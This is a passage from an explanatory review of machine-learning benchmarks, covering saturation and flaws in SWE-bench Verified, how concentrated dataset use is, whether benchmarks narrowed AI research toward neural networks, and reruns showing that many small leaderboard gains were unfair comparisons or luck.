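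The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified shows how fast this can happen. It consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model has to change a project's code so that it passes tests the model cannot see. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, and developers soon reported scores on it whenever they launched a model. Eighteen months later, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting these scores, and urged others to stop too.

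The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test explained the slow progress. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an older OpenAI model had not solved consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. For example, some tests rejected correct solutions because they required a function name that the instructions didn't give. If the other problems were sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, only about three points above the record.

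OpenAI also found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could recite some of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory. A high score could therefore partly reflect what a model had seen in training. OpenAI competes on this benchmark and was not a neutral judge, but the finding also applied to its own model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

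OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, as a replacement. Within eight months, the share of its public tasks that the best models could solve rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

A wider study suggests that coding is not unusual. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks for language models and classed 29 as highly saturated. They compared the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅:

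R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation = exp(−R²)

SE is the typical size of a difference that chance alone would produce. If the top five models have nearly equal scores, R is near 0 and saturation is near 1. Akhtar and colleagues classed a benchmark as highly saturated if its saturation was 0.7 or higher.

"Nearly half" is a rough figure because the number of saturated benchmarks depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimated chance. They treated a test with n items as if it had only √n, so that a few enormous tests would not dominate the results. For example, if the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88% on a test with 10,000 items, treating it as 100 items gives a saturation of about 0.8, which counts as highly saturated. Using all 10,000 items gives a saturation of practically 0, because a two-point gap on so large a test is very unlikely to be luck. When they tried the full number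 of items, the ranking of the benchmarks barely changed, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands.

The formula also almost automatically makes larger tests look less saturated, which weakens the finding that test size protects a benchmark. Age made little difference. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, a gap that could be due to chance. Keeping test data private did not seem to prevent saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private test data.

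Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation can be good news. If all the best models score nearly perfectly on a fair test of a skill, they may have mastered that skill. But scores can also level off because the questions models still get wrong are unanswerable, as the faults in SWE-bench Verified show.

### Many benchmarks or many kinds of question

Rapid replacement of benchmarks can make a field look more varied than it is. If every group tested its models on school mathematics, and a new set of problems replaced the old one each year, researchers would have used five datasets equally after five years. A count that pooled the years would give a Gini coefficient of 0, even though everybody used the same dataset in any given year and all five tested the same skill. SWE-bench Pro was likewise a new benchmark that tested much the same skill as SWE-bench, which is altering existing software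 so that it passes hidden tests.

There is some evidence that the kinds of question have multiplied too. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) sorts language-model benchmarks by what they test, and finds that the number of categories grew from one in 2016 to fourteen in 2024, by which time there were more than 100 benchmark suites. Newer benchmarks cover skills such as writing code and looking up facts, as well as safety and bias. These figures count what people released, though, and the earlier studies found that researchers neglect most of what others release.

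Data on use are more mixed. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to identify the datasets in more than 100,000 papers from 22 conferences. The number of papers using ImageNet peaked in 2022. From 2023, use of MMLU and two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, rose sharply. Researchers seem to have swapped one set of standard tests for another, although the paper did not calculate how concentrated use was before and after.

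They also found that papers presenting benchmarks rose from 10% of the total in 2022 to 18% in 2025, though the 2025 data were partial. Making benchmarks had become a substantial line of research in its own right. This may be partly because NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, opened a separate track for such papers in 2021.

Records of test runs look less concentrated. In the repository that *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes, the 25 most popular entries account for only about a quarter of all runs. But six of them have almost identical totals, between 4,574 and 4,662, probably because contributors copied them from the same leaderboard. The figures may reflect which leaderboards were easy to import more than which tests researchers choose.

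Vanschoren is probably right that language models ended the long dominance of individual datasets. It is much less certain that attention is now spread more evenly at any one time. Settling that would require updating Koch and colleagues' count, but their source, Papers With Code, no longer exists. Meta closed it without notice in July 2025, when it had 9,327 leaderboards, according to CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code* (2026), a page on a site that presents itself as a successor.

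Archived copies survive, so researchers could still extend the count to the middle of 2025, but *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) reports that some of the benchmark tables and links are permanently lost. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has promised to continue the project, but it accepts results only for models publicly available on its platform. A count based on its records would miss the closed models that often have the top scores.

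### Newer counts in single fields

Because there is no central source of results, researchers have begun to use language models to collect them directly from papers. Two such counts from 2026 led to almost opposite conclusions about what is wrong.

In graph learning, programs make predictions about networks of linked items, such as web pages or the atoms in a molecule. In *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) gathered 27,723 results from 885 papers. One old family of datasets was losing users. But another, which includes small networks of university web pages, appeared in 42.4% of the 2025 papers that used any of the five dataset groups Ritzert compared.

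Experts had already criticised this second family because the datasets are small and some test data leak into training. The links also hardly matter, since in 57% of the papers with results on a dataset called Cornell, every graph method scored below the best known result of a plain neural network that ignores the links. Researchers evidently kept using these datasets long after their faults were known and better ones existed.

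Research on satellite images has the opposite problem, with papers scattered across many benchmarks. In *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) examined 152 papers on general-purpose models for tasks such as mapping crops and floods. The papers used 401 different benchmarks, and more than a third of the papers with test results used none of the ten most popular benchmarks. The number of benchmarks that appeared in only one paper rose from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025.

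Because of this variety, nobody can say which model is best. Two papers reported scores of 30.1 and 62.2 for the same model on the same set of cashew-plantation images, and they did not describe their methods fully enough to explain the gap. Most repeated results agreed closely, but in 47 of 252 cases the papers differed by at least five points. Corley and colleagues want researchers to agree on a core set of tests, with further tests for special purposes, and on one program for running them.

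Their data also confirm that the Gini coefficient can be high even when no small group of datasets dominates. It was 0.51 for satellite models, not far below the 0.60 of the median task in 2020, but the three most popular benchmarks made up only 10.6% of all tests. The coefficient was high mainly because hundreds of benchmarks had hardly any users. Future counts should also report the share of the leading datasets.

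### Why researchers share datasets

None of these studies shows why use became concentrated. Pressure to beat records is one plausible cause, since a record only impresses reviewers if they know the benchmark. But researchers would also use the same few datasets if those were the best available, or if making new ones cost too much. And some would choose a popular dataset to compare their method with earlier ones, even if nobody cared about records.

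Koch and colleagues call some concentration "necessary and healthy", because a community has to work with a benchmark for a while to find out whether it measures anything useful. The satellite papers, with 401 benchmarks for 152 papers, show what happens without it. A sensible amount of concentration must lie somewhere between that and one dataset for everybody, but we can't calculate it from the counts.

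Researchers can agree completely on which tests to use and still disagree about how to do well on them, as the speech researchers did in 1987. Ritzert found that two rival designs were both doing well in graph learning, with one holding the best results on 47% of the datasets and the other on 39%.

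## Publication trends, histories and interviews: what happened to unconventional approaches

Koch and Peterson counted papers by method to find out what happened to the methods that researchers tested on datasets, which counts of datasets can't show. They base their claim that AI research became a monoculture on this count and on their interviews.

### Growth in neural networks, standstill elsewhere

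Koch and Peterson studied 90,000 papers that 14 leading AI venues published between 1993 and 2018. They searched titles, abstracts and topic labels for words associated with five approaches to AI. They then used a statistical program to estimate how fast new papers on each approach were appearing and when that rate clearly changed. The rate for neural networks rose sharply in 2013, the year after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, while the rates for the other approaches stayed roughly flat.

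Koch and Peterson write that the other approaches "effectively faded away" after 2013. Output from these approaches stayed constant, but a footnote explains that they treat this as a decline because the field was growing exponentially, so the approaches' share of it was shrinking. Suppose an approach accounts for 300 of the 1,500 papers a field produces each year, or 20%. If the field grows to 6,000 papers a year and the approach still accounts for 300, its share falls to 5%, although as many people may be working on it as before.

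This loss of standing would matter to a student choosing a subject, but it is a weaker finding than disappearance. *Cultural Evolution and Deep Learning*, a University of Chicago page about Koch's research, asks why AI research "stop[ped] exploring" alternatives to deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers). According to the count, exploration continued at about its old pace while nearly all the growth went elsewhere. The count covers only leading AI venues, so it would miss any work on decision trees that had moved to statistics journals.

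The timing makes it harder to argue that benchmarks alone narrowed machine learning research to one approach. Benchmark contests began in 1987, but over the next 25 years several approaches became popular in turn. Decision trees and Bayesian networks were popular until the early 1990s, support vector machines in the mid-1990s, and more flexible Bayesian models in the 2000s.

Koch and Peterson argue that accuracy mattered most in those years but that other qualities still counted. The first editor of the field's first journal asked for theoretical and psychological evaluations as well as test results. Papers often included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples and so shows which methods learn from little data. Tables of final scores later replaced most of these curves. Computers at the time were also too slow, and datasets too small, for any one approach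 to perform much better than the others.

A later version of the paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes a "symbiosis" between benchmarks and deep learning. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, and large neural networks excelled at it. The networks were also so hard to understand that reviewers had little but benchmark scores to judge them by. This explanation fits the dates better because it requires both benchmarks and deep learning, and deep learning arrived only around 2012. But it is hard to test, since the two came together only once.

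### More topics, until 2017

In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020) counted topics instead of methods. They identified the AI papers among 1.84 million preprints posted up to August 2020, then used a program to group words that tended to appear together in the abstracts into 750 topics. They discarded topics that were too general to be meaningful.

They measured variety in three ways. One was evenness, meaning how equally the papers were spread over the topics. Another was the total distance between topics, where two topics are far apart if they seldom appear in the same paper. The last, Rao-Stirling diversity, combines the two:

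D = ΣᵢΣⱼ pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ is topic i's share of the research and dᵢⱼ is the distance between topics i and j. An invented field with only two topics shows how the measures differ:

| Shares of the two topics | Distance between them | Evenness (1 − Σpᵢ²) | Total distance | Rao-Stirling diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 90% and 10% | 1.0 | 0.18 | 1.0 | 0.18 |
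| 50% and 50% | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

Evenness and Rao-Stirling diversity both rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising in about 2017. Total distance, which ignores how many papers a topic has, mostly grew and levelled off earlier. Klinger and colleagues found broadly the same pattern when they used a different method of finding topics, a different definition of AI, or equal numbers of papers from each year. In some of these checks, variety fell slightly at the end of the period.

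So the variety of topics increased during the years in which Koch and Peterson see a monoculture forming. Both findings can be right if researchers were applying one method to many new subjects. This analysis counts both subjects, such as medical scans, and techniques as topics, so growth in the number of subjects could hide a loss of techniques. There is some sign of such a loss. Topics typical of symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic, lost share, and statistical methods outside deep learning also lost share slightly from the mid-2010s.

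Lotfi and colleagues cite this work as evidence that AI research has come to focus on narrower themes. That overstates the results. Variety stopped growing, but at a higher level than before deep learning became dominant.

### Neural networks in the wilderness

Historical cases can show how an approach lost support, which publication counts cannot. The best-known case is neural networks, which most of the field neglected from the late 1990s until 2012. Lotfi and colleagues say that support vector machines looked stronger on the benchmarks of the time, so researchers sensibly moved to them and set aside neural networks, which later proved more successful.

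At least one famous benchmark does not fit this account. On the 1999 MNIST leaderboard, the best neural networks made fewer mistakes than a support vector machine. The comparison is not quite even, because training on distorted images helped the networks, but the results gave no reason to abandon neural networks.

Koch and Peterson give other reasons for the neglect of neural networks. Training one took patience, luck and many attempts, with no guarantee of finding the best solution, and it was very slow on the computers of the day. Support vector machines scored well and had mathematical guarantees, which theorists liked. Respect for theory, which critics of benchmarks often want to count for more, probably helped to push out the unconventional approach in this case.

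The dispute over neural networks continued long after they had become dominant. In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht, accepting a prize for earlier work on training support vector machines efficiently, compared deep learning to alchemy because so much of it was trial and error. Yann LeCun replied that keeping to methods one has a theory for is like looking for lost keys under the street light.

Machine translation had a similar delay. Statistical systems used pairs of translated texts to learn which words and phrases tend to correspond, then pieced translations together. Neural systems use a network that takes in the whole sentence and produces the translation. According to Lotfi and colleagues, researchers had tried neural translation by 1997, but it became competitive only around 2014. They argue that benchmarks delayed it because a new method had to match a mature rival's scores at the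 first attempt, but concede that benchmarks "eventually validated" it.

It is hard to say how much of that 17-year delay was due to benchmarks. A low score in 1997 accurately reflected how well neural translation worked at the time. With more support, researchers might have developed better training methods sooner, but they would still have had to wait for faster chips and larger collections of text. Once those arrived, benchmark scores helped neural translation quickly replace the rival approach.

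Another common example is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. When a network that reads a sequence one item at a time is trained, the correction for an early item has to pass back through every later step. If each step keeps 90% of the correction, less than 0.003% is left after 100 steps, and the network learns almost nothing from the early item. The LSTM was designed to solve this problem by adding a path along which the correction can travel nearly unchanged.

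The LSTM took many years to become a standard tool. But in 2014 a reviewer for NIPS (now NeurIPS) pointed to Alex Graves's speech recognition work with LSTMs as the state of the art, and listed papers going back to 2007. LSTMs evidently scored well before they were widely adopted, so it is difficult to argue that benchmarks held them back. But a good score does not always lead other researchers to adopt a method.

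### How a benchmark rescued an unfashionable approach

In the ImageNet contests of 2010 and 2011, nobody entered a deep neural network, and the best error rate was 25.8%. The only such entry in 2012, AlexNet, had an error rate of 16.4%, about ten percentage points below the runner-up's. By 2014 nearly all the entries were deep networks. Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, quote three leaders of the neural-network revival, LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who recalled that most of the field had "largely forsaken" such networks until the 2012 contest.

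The best evidence against the claim that benchmarks shut out unconventional work is Andrew Gordon Wilson's account of how deep learning gained acceptance. *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2023) collects the views of several researchers, including Wilson. He recalls a "stigma" around deep learning and says that it took a striking result on a benchmark everyone understood to change people's minds. He thinks that without such benchmarks, acceptance might have taken many more years or never have come.

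Nobody can check what would have happened without ImageNet, but the speed of the change supports Wilson. The publication data that show no growth in other methods also show an outside method entering the mainstream within a year of one good result. A theorist who disliked neural networks could dismiss an argument for them much more easily than a ten-point lead on the benchmark.

Winning a contest was not always enough to draw attention to an approach. Dotan and Milli point out that Schmidhuber's team won four computer vision contests with deep networks between May 2011 and September 2012, but that these wins made far less impression than the one at ImageNet. One difference was the size of the contest. In 2010 ImageNet had about 1.46 million images in 1,000 classes, while PASCAL VOC, an older and better established contest, had 19,737 images in 20 classes. When ImageNet's creators first presented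 it in 2009, sceptics asked why anyone would attempt thousands of kinds of object when programs could not yet recognise one properly.

In Dotan and Milli's view, the 2012 contest changed the standard of success as well as the favourite method. Suppose method A is right 70% of the time after training on a thousand images and 80% after a million, while method B is right 50% and 90% of the time. Method A wins a contest with a thousand images, and method B wins one with a million. Both results are correct, but whoever picks the contest decides which conditions matter. They argue that picking the larger one also favours organisations that can afford the computers, uses more energy, and encourages companies to collect personal data.

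They are right that a single contest cannot show that one method is better everywhere. A hospital with 300 scans of a rare disease has good reason to prefer method A. But many users have plenty of data, and the large contest was the fairer test for them. It also doesn't seem that anyone made ImageNet large to help neural networks, since no one entered one in the contest's first two years.

The ImageNet story also suggests a benefit of concentrating research on a few datasets. AlexNet changed minds because so many people were watching the same contest. If a field's papers were spread over hundreds of benchmarks, an outsider could win by just as much and hardly anyone might notice.

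### The reviews of the GAN paper

Most accounts of how reviewers treated new ideas depend on memory, but the reviews of one famous paper are public. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) proposed training two networks against each other. One turns random numbers into samples, such as images, and the other estimates the probability that a sample came from the real training data. The first network learns to make the second one err, so its samples become harder to tell from real data. The method, known as a GAN, became one of the most cited in machine learning.

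Lotfi and colleagues quote a reviewer who thought that the paper might not yet be strong enough for the conference. They conclude that the usual ways of judging papers could not easily measure the value of a new framework. The full set of reviews on the NIPS site makes a weaker case:

| Reviewer | View of the idea | Main complaints | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Interesting and seemingly new | Preliminary; simple theory and basic experiments | Accept |
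| 19 | Interesting and appealing | Resembles a 1992 method; no direct comparison with the state of the art | Perhaps not ready; try again |
| 32 | An interesting step | Too few results on real tasks or datasets | None stated |

Two of the three did want more test results, as critics of benchmarks would expect. In their reply, the authors defended their new idea by showing that it had met the usual standard for tests. They listed four recent papers on similar methods, showed that these had used equally small datasets, and noted that they had added results on CIFAR-10.

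But the conference accepted the paper, even though its authors did not claim to beat existing methods and only one reviewer clearly recommended it. These reviewers preferred a better score but did not insist on one. The idea soon became conventional. In the collection that Goldblum and colleagues edited, Wilson complains of a "herd mentality" in research and gives GANs as an example of a subject that too many people once worked on.

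### The cases nobody writes up

Historians chose all these cases because the neglected idea eventually succeeded. Suppose a field ignores 100 unusual ideas, of which 5 are valuable and 95 lead nowhere. If the 5 later succeed, a historian who starts from today's successes will find only those 5 and conclude that the field was wrong every time, even though it was right about the other 95.

The same bias can also hide valuable ideas that never recovered. If only two of the five valuable ideas are ever tried again, the other three look just like the 95 failures. Abandoned methods leave few records because researchers move to other subjects, conferences seldom publish failed experiments, and most rejected papers have no public reviews. Histories can therefore show how a good idea might lose support and then recover, but not how often this happens or how many good ideas never recover.

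### What researchers remember

Interviews could fill part of the gap, since people remember ideas they gave up. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 language researchers for about an hour each between November 2022 and May 2023. The researchers disagreed sharply about benchmarks. Some regretted that ideas lost funding when they did not score well at once, and mentioned the neglect of neural networks before 2011. Others said that benchmarks had brought people together and helped the field give up elegant techniques that did not work well.

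Some interviewees described strong pressure to conform. One said that a promising technique draws everybody in and "everything else gets abandoned". Another said that papers that break with the current approach get bad reviews, and that bad reviews are now fatal. But more interviewees blamed the problems with reviewing on the field's rapid growth, which had left much of the reviewing to junior researchers.

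Many also described a cycle in which people rush to apply an important paper's method to every task they can find. After a few years the easy results run out, and attention turns to the method's faults and to new designs. If this is right, a study of the field during the rush would make a temporary focus on one method look permanent.

Several interviewees thought that the latest cycle had gone further than earlier ones, and citation data partly support them. In 2021, 46.7% of the papers in the main archive of language research cited BERT, a language model that researchers adapt to their own tasks. Only two other papers had ever passed 20% in a single year. Some papers cite BERT without using it, so the figure overstates how many depended on it.

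Gururaja and colleagues interviewed only people with at least three publications in the field, and they acknowledge that their sample represents those who succeeded and stayed. One interviewee mentioned colleagues from linguistics departments who had left because they felt alienated by the focus on machine learning. Interviews with those colleagues would have given better evidence of what the field pushed out.

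Bao, Lu and Li come closer to following the people who did not switch in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2026). They tracked 5,359 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences between 2003 and 2012. For each later year, they scored from 0 to 100 how closely a researcher's new papers resembled that person's earlier ones. After 2013, ten extra points of similarity were associated with about 0.28 more papers a year at these conferences, but a citation rank 1.8 percentile points lower.

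Researchers who stayed close to their earlier work could therefore still publish, and their loss in citations was small. The loss was near zero until 2015 and then grew, and the declining popularity of their topics accounted for only about a fifth of it. When Bao and colleagues instead compared 926 matched pairs of researchers, the more persistent ones still published more, but the difference in citations could have been due to chance.

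The measure is limited because it compares researchers only with their own past work. Somebody who had worked on neural networks since 1990 would count as persistent, while somebody who took up a strange new idea in 2015 would not. It also covers people only while they keep publishing. Bao and colleagues found that those who left were mostly junior researchers with few papers, and that researchers who had stuck closely to their earlier work were not detectably more likely to leave.

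### Hardware, money and success

Even if other approaches did decline, benchmarks may not have been the cause. One rival explanation is what the computer scientist Sara Hooker calls the hardware lottery. As Klinger and colleagues summarise it, whether researchers adopt an idea depends on its merits and on whether suitable chips, software and data exist. The main ideas behind deep learning date from the 1950s and 1980s, but researchers could not use them on a large scale until they had graphics chips.

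Hardware explains the timing much better than benchmarks do. In 2007 Andrew Ng and students showed that graphics chips could train neural networks much faster. AlexNet had nearly the same design as a network LeCun built in 1989, but Koch and Peterson report that it had 60 million parameters, compared with about 10,000 in the older network. They add that the rival methods could not make nearly as much use of the new chips or larger datasets.

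Software can have a similar effect. Some of the people Gururaja and colleagues interviewed used to write their own programs for each project, but almost everyone now uses the same few free packages. This has cut the time a new student needs to get started from six months to a few weeks, but it has also made methods that the packages don't support harder to try by comparison. Alex Smola, another contributor to the collection by Goldblum and colleagues, makes a similar point about chips. Manufacturers now build them to suit the transformer, the network design behind most language models, so a rival design must either be far better or run well on the same chips.

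Even if the hardware explanation is right, benchmarks still played some part. A contest that scores only accuracy ignores how much computing a method uses, so a method that can use a hundred times more computing gets full credit for the accuracy it gains. If contests had also counted computing time against entrants, the new chips would have given neural networks a smaller advantage.

Industry money may also have narrowed research. Klinger and colleagues found that companies accounted for about 10% of participation in AI research, ten times their share in the other sciences on the same preprint site. In equal-sized samples of papers published after 2015, research involving companies was less varied on every measure. An anonymous scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing power was the easiest option because some improvement was guaranteed. Such caution comes from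 business and would exist without leaderboards, though a leaderboard makes the improvement easy to show to a manager.

The evidence is weaker for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 of them, controlling for how much each had published. In all twelve versions of the analysis that accounted for how research was spread across topics, companies' research was narrower than that of other organisations, but the difference was statistically significant in only three. The narrowest organisations included Google and Microsoft, but also MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley. Most of the money also arrived after neural networks had started to outperform other methods, so it is unlikely to have created their dominant position, though it may have entrenched it.

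The simplest explanation is that researchers moved to neural networks because neural networks worked better. After 2012 they became the leading approach in image recognition, speech, translation and protein structure prediction. When one approach does so well on so many problems, continuing to divide effort equally among approaches would waste much of it.

It is still unclear whether the move went too far. Zachary Lipton, also writing in the collection by Goldblum and colleagues, thinks an older kind of network might have achieved similar results if researchers had given it as much computing power, data and effort as they gave the transformer. That is an opinion, and testing it at full scale would be extremely expensive. It also compares only two kinds of neural network, so even if Lipton is right, it would not follow that support vector machines or symbolic AI deserved more support.

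These explanations overlap too much in time for publication trends to separate them. Still, benchmarks had been in place for 25 years without producing a monoculture, and the narrowing came soon after the hardware did. Benchmarks probably sped up the narrowing rather than starting it, by showing everybody at once which approach was ahead and by leaving the cost of achieving a result out of the score.

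## Repeated experiments: whether small leaderboard gains were real progress

Researchers can check whether small reported gains on benchmarks are real by rerunning published methods under equal conditions or testing them on new data. These experiments cannot show what people would have worked on instead. Their results differ a great deal between fields.

### Metric learning under equal conditions

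Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, which is useful for image search. Two classic training rules, the contrastive loss and the triplet loss, date from 2006. The contrastive loss pulls images of the same class together and pushes other pairs apart. The triplet loss requires each image to be closer, by a set margin, to an image of its own class than to one of another class. By 2019, many papers reported more than twice the accuracy of the contrastive loss.

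Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found that many of these comparisons were unfair. One widely cited 2017 paper used the ResNet50 network, while its rivals used the weaker GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 matched photographs of birds correctly 48.7% of the time and GoogleNet 41.1%, so much of the reported gain probably came from the network. The code for a 2019 paper contained a setting, not mentioned in the paper, that added two points on the same photographs. Most papers also had no separate data for choosing settings and reported the best test score reached during training.

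The reported scores for the old methods, by contrast, were too low. Some of them seem to come from a 2016 paper that used only a small part of the available image pairs and set the triplet margin to 1, when the best value is around 0.1. Later papers mostly copied these scores instead of running the old methods themselves.

Musgrave and colleagues gave every method the same network and image processing. For each method, a program tried 50 combinations of settings and chose among them without looking at the test data. They then trained each method ten times with its best settings. The table gives the average percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour belonged to the same class, for some of the methods they tried:

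| Method | Year | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric learning | – | 51.1 | 46.9 | 50.7 |
| Contrastive loss | 2006 | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet loss | 2006 | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| CosFace | 2018 | 67.3 | 85.5 | 75.8 |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 67.5 | 85.4 | 76.2 |
| SoftTriple | 2019 | 67.3 | 84.5 | 76.1 |
| FastAP | 2019 | 63.2 | 78.5 | 72.6 |

On birds, the contrastive loss scored higher than every later method. On cars and products, the best newer methods beat it by three to four points, well beyond the variation between training runs. So thirteen years of work had produced some real progress, but far less than a doubling.

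CosFace and ArcFace, two methods from face recognition, did well on all three datasets. Metric learning papers had consistently left such methods out of their comparisons, although they aren't specific to faces. Researchers had evidently been comparing variations on their own methods while overlooking good ones from a neighboring field.

Testing every method under the same conditions can also be unfair, since a method designed for unusual conditions may need them to perform well. FastAP did badly with batches of 32 images, but on bird images it matched the other methods with batches of 256.

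### Neural recommenders and their weak rivals

Recommender systems predict which films or products a person will like, and between 2015 and 2018 neural networks came to dominate research on them. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, collected 18 papers on neural recommenders from four leading conferences. They could rerun only seven with reasonable effort, and simple methods, such as recommending what people with similar tastes liked, often beat six of those. On one dataset, recommending the most popular items to everybody worked better than a neural method from 2018. It placed the item a user had actually chosen among its top five suggestions 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the neural method.

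A larger study by some of the same researchers, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), reached much the same conclusion. They could rerun the neural methods from 12 of 26 papers, and older or simpler methods beat 11 of the 12. The remaining neural method was clearly better on only one dataset.

Weak comparisons had spread from paper to paper. An influential neural method from 2017 became the standard baseline for most later ones, but its published code used the test data to decide how long to train, and in the rerun it did not beat the best older methods on either of its datasets. Once reviewers accepted it as the baseline, a later paper could report an improvement over it and still have worse results than researchers had achieved years earlier.

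The reruns somewhat favoured the simple methods, which Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tuned afresh. With one exception, they kept the published settings for the neural methods, reasoning that these should still be the best because the data and test procedure were the same. More tuning might have helped some of the neural methods, but their inventors had every reason to choose good settings, so it probably would not have reversed most of the results. Nobody knows how the methods in the 14 papers they could not rerun would have performed.

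Benchmarks were only part of the problem. Recommender researchers were largely free to pick their own datasets, metrics and baselines, and an earlier critique cited by Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues partly blamed the lack of standard benchmarks. The field's most famous contest, run by Netflix, had worked well. *Datasets*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness and machine learning, recounts that matrix factorization had been proposed for recommending films by 1998, but its advantage became clear only with the Netflix leaderboard. This method describes users and films by a few numbers each and predicts ratings from how well the numbers match. It was also among the older methods that the neural recommenders failed to beat consistently.

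### The same faults in other fields

Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Learning Yet?*, reviewed 107 critical studies from across machine learning and repeatedly found the same faults. In information retrieval, a method from 2004 was still better than every neural method up to 2019. In 2018, a set of small training tricks raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet by four points, which put it ahead of newer networks that were thought to be better. As these examples show, an older method may look outdated only because nobody has tuned it recently.

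Researchers sometimes credited the wrong part of a new method for its gains. PPO, a popular way of training agents by trial and error, scored higher than its predecessor, TRPO. But PPO's code contained refinements that TRPO's lacked. Adding these refinements made more difference to the scores than changing the algorithm, although PPO still scored higher when both methods had them.

Differences in scoring could also produce an apparent gain. Machine translation researchers use a score called BLEU, which measures how closely a program's wording matches a human translation. Choices such as whether to ignore capital letters could change a system's BLEU score by as much as 1.8 points, while only 0.14 points separated the top two systems on one leaderboard.

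Liao and colleagues set out to collect criticism, so their review cannot show how common these faults are. A researcher who reran a set of papers and found nothing wrong would also have had less reason to publish. The recommender studies are stronger evidence of how common the faults are, because they took every relevant paper from particular conferences and years.

### How luck can set a record

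A small gain can also come from luck, even when the comparison is fair. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering any given question of a certain kind, and a researcher tests it on n = 1,000 such questions. The standard error, which is the typical distance between its score and its true accuracy, is:

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0126, or 1.26 percentage points

Suppose the researcher makes ten variants that are all exactly as good as the original and reports the best one. If their errors are independent, the best of the ten will score on average 1.54 standard errors, or about 1.9 points, above its true accuracy. Readers will see a score of nearly 82% for a method that is no better than the old one, and the gain will disappear on new questions.

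Errors are not independent in practice, because the variants answer the same questions and tend to fail on the same hard ones. This shrinks the effect. Let d be the share of questions on which one of two variants is right and the other wrong. Then, roughly:

average lucky gain = m × √(d / 2n)

Here m depends on the number of variants and is 1.54 for ten. With independent errors at 80% accuracy, two variants agree on 68% of the questions, so d is 0.32. The table shows the lucky gain in percentage points for closer agreement and for other numbers of variants:

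| Variants tried | Independent errors (68% agreement) | 85% agreement | 95% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 27 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.3 |

Training also involves chance. It starts from random numbers and goes through the examples in random order, so training the same network twice gives two different scores. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured such effects on five tasks by changing one source of chance at a time and retraining 200 times. The choice of training and test examples contributed the most variance. The random starting numbers, the source researchers most often check, usually contributed less than half as much.

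They then compared this variation with the improvements listed on Papers With Code. The average published gain was only about twice the standard deviation of a method's score between runs. In simulations, they accepted a new method if it beat the old one by this margin in a single run of each. This rule wrongly accepted about 10% of methods that were no better and missed about 75% of methods that were better by a useful amount.

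Missed improvements may narrow research more than false records do. A false record wastes other researchers' time, but they may discover that it is false when they build on it. If a good idea does badly in its only test, its inventor may drop it without anyone else hearing of it.

Bouthillier and colleagues recommend running the old and new methods many times, varying as many of the random choices as possible, and counting how often the new one scores higher. In their simulations, this kept false improvements to about 5% and cut missed improvements to about 30%. Varying everything, including the search for good settings, took 1,070 hours of computing for 100 runs. Doing that search only once reduced the time to 21 hours and worked almost as well, so researchers can do better than a single run without an enormous amount of computing.

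### When the choice of tasks picks the winner

Many benchmarks average the scores on several chosen tasks. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) tested how much the choice of tasks matters, using 55 language models and the eight tasks of SuperGLUE. Across the 70 possible sets of four tasks, six different models came first, and the order of the top three changed almost every time.

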